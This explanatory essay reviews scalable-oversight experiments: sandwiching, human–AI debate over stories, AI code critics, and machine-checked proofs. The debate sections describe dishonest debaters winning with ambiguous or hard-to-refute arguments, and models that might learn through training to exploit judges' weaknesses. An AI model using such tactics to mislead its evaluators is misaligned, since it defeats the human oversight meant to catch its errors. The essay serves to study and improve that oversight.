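To test whether a method helps people supervise a model that knows more than they do, researchers need someone who knows the right answers. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching, which uses a model whose ability falls between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then judge the results. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature. If a method keeps passing such tests, researchers have some reason to trust it on tasks where the model surpasses the experts as well.

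A sandwiching experiment needs experts who agree with one another. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study agreed poorly about which AI answers were correct, so an experiment using those answers would have no clear gold label.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an early, simplified version. They used published answer keys instead of experts, and participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions, many on specialised subjects. Another group had five minutes to answer each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, too long to read in that time. Participants earned at least $20 an hour, with no reward for correct answers, and saw the right answer after each question.

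| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either did alone. This result comes from only four people per task, because the researchers excluded one person in each group who had beaten the model without help. The design requires participants who know less than the model, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusions make it harder to see cases where the model's help is useless.

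Participants were also too confident. When the researchers combined the four people's answers, weighted by confidence, the group was virtually certain of 84 exam answers but got about one in five of them wrong.

### Did people evaluate the model or defer to it?

Bowman and colleagues' participants reported cross-examining the model, for example by asking about each answer separately and looking for contradictions. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on exam questions, participants sent more messages when they got the answer wrong (5.6 on average) than when they got it right (4.5). In a second set of data from the same researchers, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6.

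People probably talk longer about hard questions, so cross-examination may still have been useful. But Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gain could have come from participants simply answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

A rough calculation supports them. After allowing for lucky guesses among four options, people who scored 57.2% alone knew about 43% of the answers. Suppose they gave those answers and copied the model on the other 57% of questions, where it was right 57.2% of the time. They would score

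0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

which is almost exactly what they did score, without catching a single error. In practice, copying would probably have worked less well, because questions that people can't answer tend to be harder for a model too. That leaves some room for genuine evaluation.

For the stories, the same calculation predicts 72%, while participants scored 77%. They had the story on the screen and often asked the model for quotations they could look up, so they may have been checking its answers. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and accuracy on this task. With only four participants, a five-point difference is weak evidence.

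If people know a share *k* of the answers and the model is right with probability *m* on any question, this strategy beats the model alone by

*k*(1 − *m*)

With *k* at 0.43, the gain is 18 percentage points for a model that is right 57% of the time, but only four points for one that is right 90% of the time. The gain shrinks further if the better model also knows the answers that people know. When people know none of the answers, the gain is zero. In Recchia and colleagues' study, participants' first answers were barely better than guesses, and their final answers were slightly less accurate than those of the model they questioned.

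### Debates about stories

Debate rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Four experiments from 2022 to 2024 tested this by having human judges answer hard two-choice questions about stories.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for each answer and pick supporting quotations. The 194 judges had 90 seconds to look at the story, and earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a correct answer. The quotations made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not clearly improve their accuracy further.

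The arguments may have failed because neither side replied to the other, so in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), writers added counter-arguments. The researchers kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a trial and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. The reward scheme favored abstaining when judges were less than 60% sure, a threshold the researchers later raised to 75%. Judges abstained more often at the higher threshold, but the arguments did not significantly change their accuracy at either threshold.

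In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges could not read the story and saw only what the debaters wrote and the short passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the debaters belonged to New York University's debate team. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges received an hourly wage regardless of their score, but competed on a leaderboard.

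Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with AI models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The judges again could not read the story, and were told to trust only verified quotations. The researchers chose 21 judges from 30 recruits based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations.

| Debaters | What judges could read | Without debate | With debate |
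|---|---|---|---|
| Hired writers, two rounds (2022) | Story for up to five minutes, and quotations | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| People (2023) | Quotations only | 74% with one adviser | 84% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Quotations only | 80% with one adviser | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | Quotations only | 78% with one adviser | 88% |

(The first row covers the 60% threshold and counts abstentions as not correct.)

### Why it mattered that judges could not read the story

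In the 2022 experiments, judges could look at the story themselves, and the quotations pointed them to the useful parts. The arguments gave them little they could not already find. In the later experiments, judges depended on the advisers for all their evidence. A single adviser defending a wrong answer could leave out the decisive passage, but in a debate the opponent had a reason to quote it. When Michael and colleagues reviewed judges' mistakes with a single human adviser, about half involved a dishonest adviser who withheld key evidence.

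*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gives two further reasons why a single adviser does worse. The judge cannot compare the two cases side by side, and an adviser without an opponent can more easily exploit the judge's weaknesses.

The later results also look better because of what debate was compared with. Parrish and colleagues compared it with quotations alone, while the later studies, by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, compared it with an adviser who was wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues' judges were right 60% of the time with no help and 88% of the time with debate, but the main test had no group that saw quotations without arguments. The quotations might therefore account for much of the increase. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, quotations improved accuracy while a debate did not.

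Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. They also note that their debaters differed from the judges only in having access to the text. The judges could understand a passage of science fiction once they saw it, but a person who cannot follow a proof in number theory gains much less from seeing the decisive line.

When the gap is in reasoning, debate may fail in another way. AISI describes earlier experiments at OpenAI in which dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or with complicated arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Theorists have since proposed a form of debate meant to avoid the problem with complicated arguments, but AISI notes that nobody has tested it with people.

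Debate has had some success outside reading tasks. In Rahman and colleagues' study of COVID-19 claims, it raised the accuracy of judges who already held views on the pandemic to 70%. The best AI judges, which were told to adopt human-like personas, reached 78.5% after a debate. But they may have had more prior information about the subject, so the gap does not show that they were better at evaluating arguments.

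Even in the debates about stories, some errors came from carelessness. Michael and colleagues' judges chose the wrong answer in about 24 of the 154 debates between people. In 38% of those, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could reply. A mistake could have several causes. The leaderboard may have encouraged early stopping, because judges lost points for each extra round. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round or rewarding correct answers more.

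The scoring also shows how costly overconfidence can be. A judge's score was

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × extra rounds

A judge who gives each answer 50% and stops at once scores −1. The score is about −0.07 for a judge who assigns 95% probability to the right answer and about −4.3 for one who assigns it 5%. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 with a single human adviser. With the single adviser, they would have scored better by giving each answer 50% at the start and stopping there.

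### AI critics that find bugs

Another way to help evaluators is to have an AI look for specific faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to critique code. They compared it with contractors from the group that rated ChatGPT's answers for training. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience programming in Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

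Other contractors had planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, with instructions to choose bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed. This should have put the AI at a disadvantage, but the AI critic still caught many more of the bugs than the human reviewers did. So did ordinary ChatGPT, which had no special training in finding planted bugs.

McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons for the human reviewers' poor results, in order of importance: the reviewers wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes lacked specialised knowledge (such as how a particular software library works), and some bugs were hard to spot. A short review may reflect low effort, but a reviewer who spends 50 minutes on a piece of code may write little because they see nothing else wrong.

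A critique can make the reviewer's job easier. One program in the study was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's address started with those characters. The critic pointed out that an attacker could pass this check by using a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir-copy". A reviewer might never think of this, but could confirm it in seconds after reading the critique. In the model of effort and skill, the critic raises *d*, the chance that a reviewer's check exposes an error.

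AI critics also invent bugs. Reviewers who started from the AI's critique wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone. They invented fewer problems than the AI did alone, but reported more false or trivial problems than people without help. They often deleted some of the AI's comments and less often added their own. McAleese and colleagues did not know how many false alarms would be acceptable in training. They measured review quality but did not test whether better reviews produced a better model.

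The critic also examined ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged and its critiques may have swayed some contractors. Even so, they suggest the first raters missed errors they could have recognised with help.

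### What these methods assume about people

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell argued that aligning AI with human values depends on unanswered questions about human reasoning, emotion and bias, which only experiments on people can settle. For example, a theorist can prove that honesty wins a debate if judges recognise a good rebuttal, but whether real judges do so has to be tested. If people reliably fall for a certain kind of bad argument, training AI debaters to win will teach them to use it.

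The experiments so far give only a partial answer. When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. This supports the hope that competition favours the truth, but the researchers did not repeat the test with human judges. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have missed the best ways to deceive a judge, which a model might discover over many rounds of training.

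People's abilities also limit how far researchers can rely on AI judges as stand-ins for human ones. An AI judge may see through an argument that would fool a person, or fall for one that wouldn't. AISI therefore recommends testing such methods on people, including checking whether small changes in the input lead to very different verdicts.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Supporters of scalable oversight reply that evaluators do not need to match the model's ability, because recognising a good answer is often easier than finding one. Someone who cannot solve a hard sudoku can still check a completed grid. But checking is not always easier. Recchia and colleagues cite 2025 research by Sinha and colleagues in which language models often failed to show that a subtly wrong program was wrong, even when they could write a correct one.

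Machine-checked proof is the clearest case in the supporters' favour. Someone states a claim in a formal language that a computer can process, such as "this program never reads memory outside its own data". An AI then writes a proof, and a separate program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The proof may be too long for anyone to read, but nobody needs to. Unless the checking program has a fault, a wrong proof will fail however convincing it looks.

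A person must still confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list and asks for a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that returns an empty list every time meets that requirement, so the developer must also specify that the output contains exactly the same items as the input. The proof checker cannot detect that this second requirement is missing, because it checks only the claim it receives.

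Even an accurate statement may cover only certain conditions. For example, a proof might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error if its input stays below a set size. It would not show that the program gives correct results or is safe with larger inputs. An evaluator who reads only "proved secure" could trust the software far more than the proof justifies.

An evaluator may not know enough to write the statement. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to people who describe in ordinary language the software they want an AI to build. They know what they want but cannot fully specify it or check the result. The paper tests how close a method brings their results to what the AI would produce under expert supervision. For many other outputs, such as a summary or medical advice, even experts cannot write a complete formal statement, so a person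 still has to judge these outputs.
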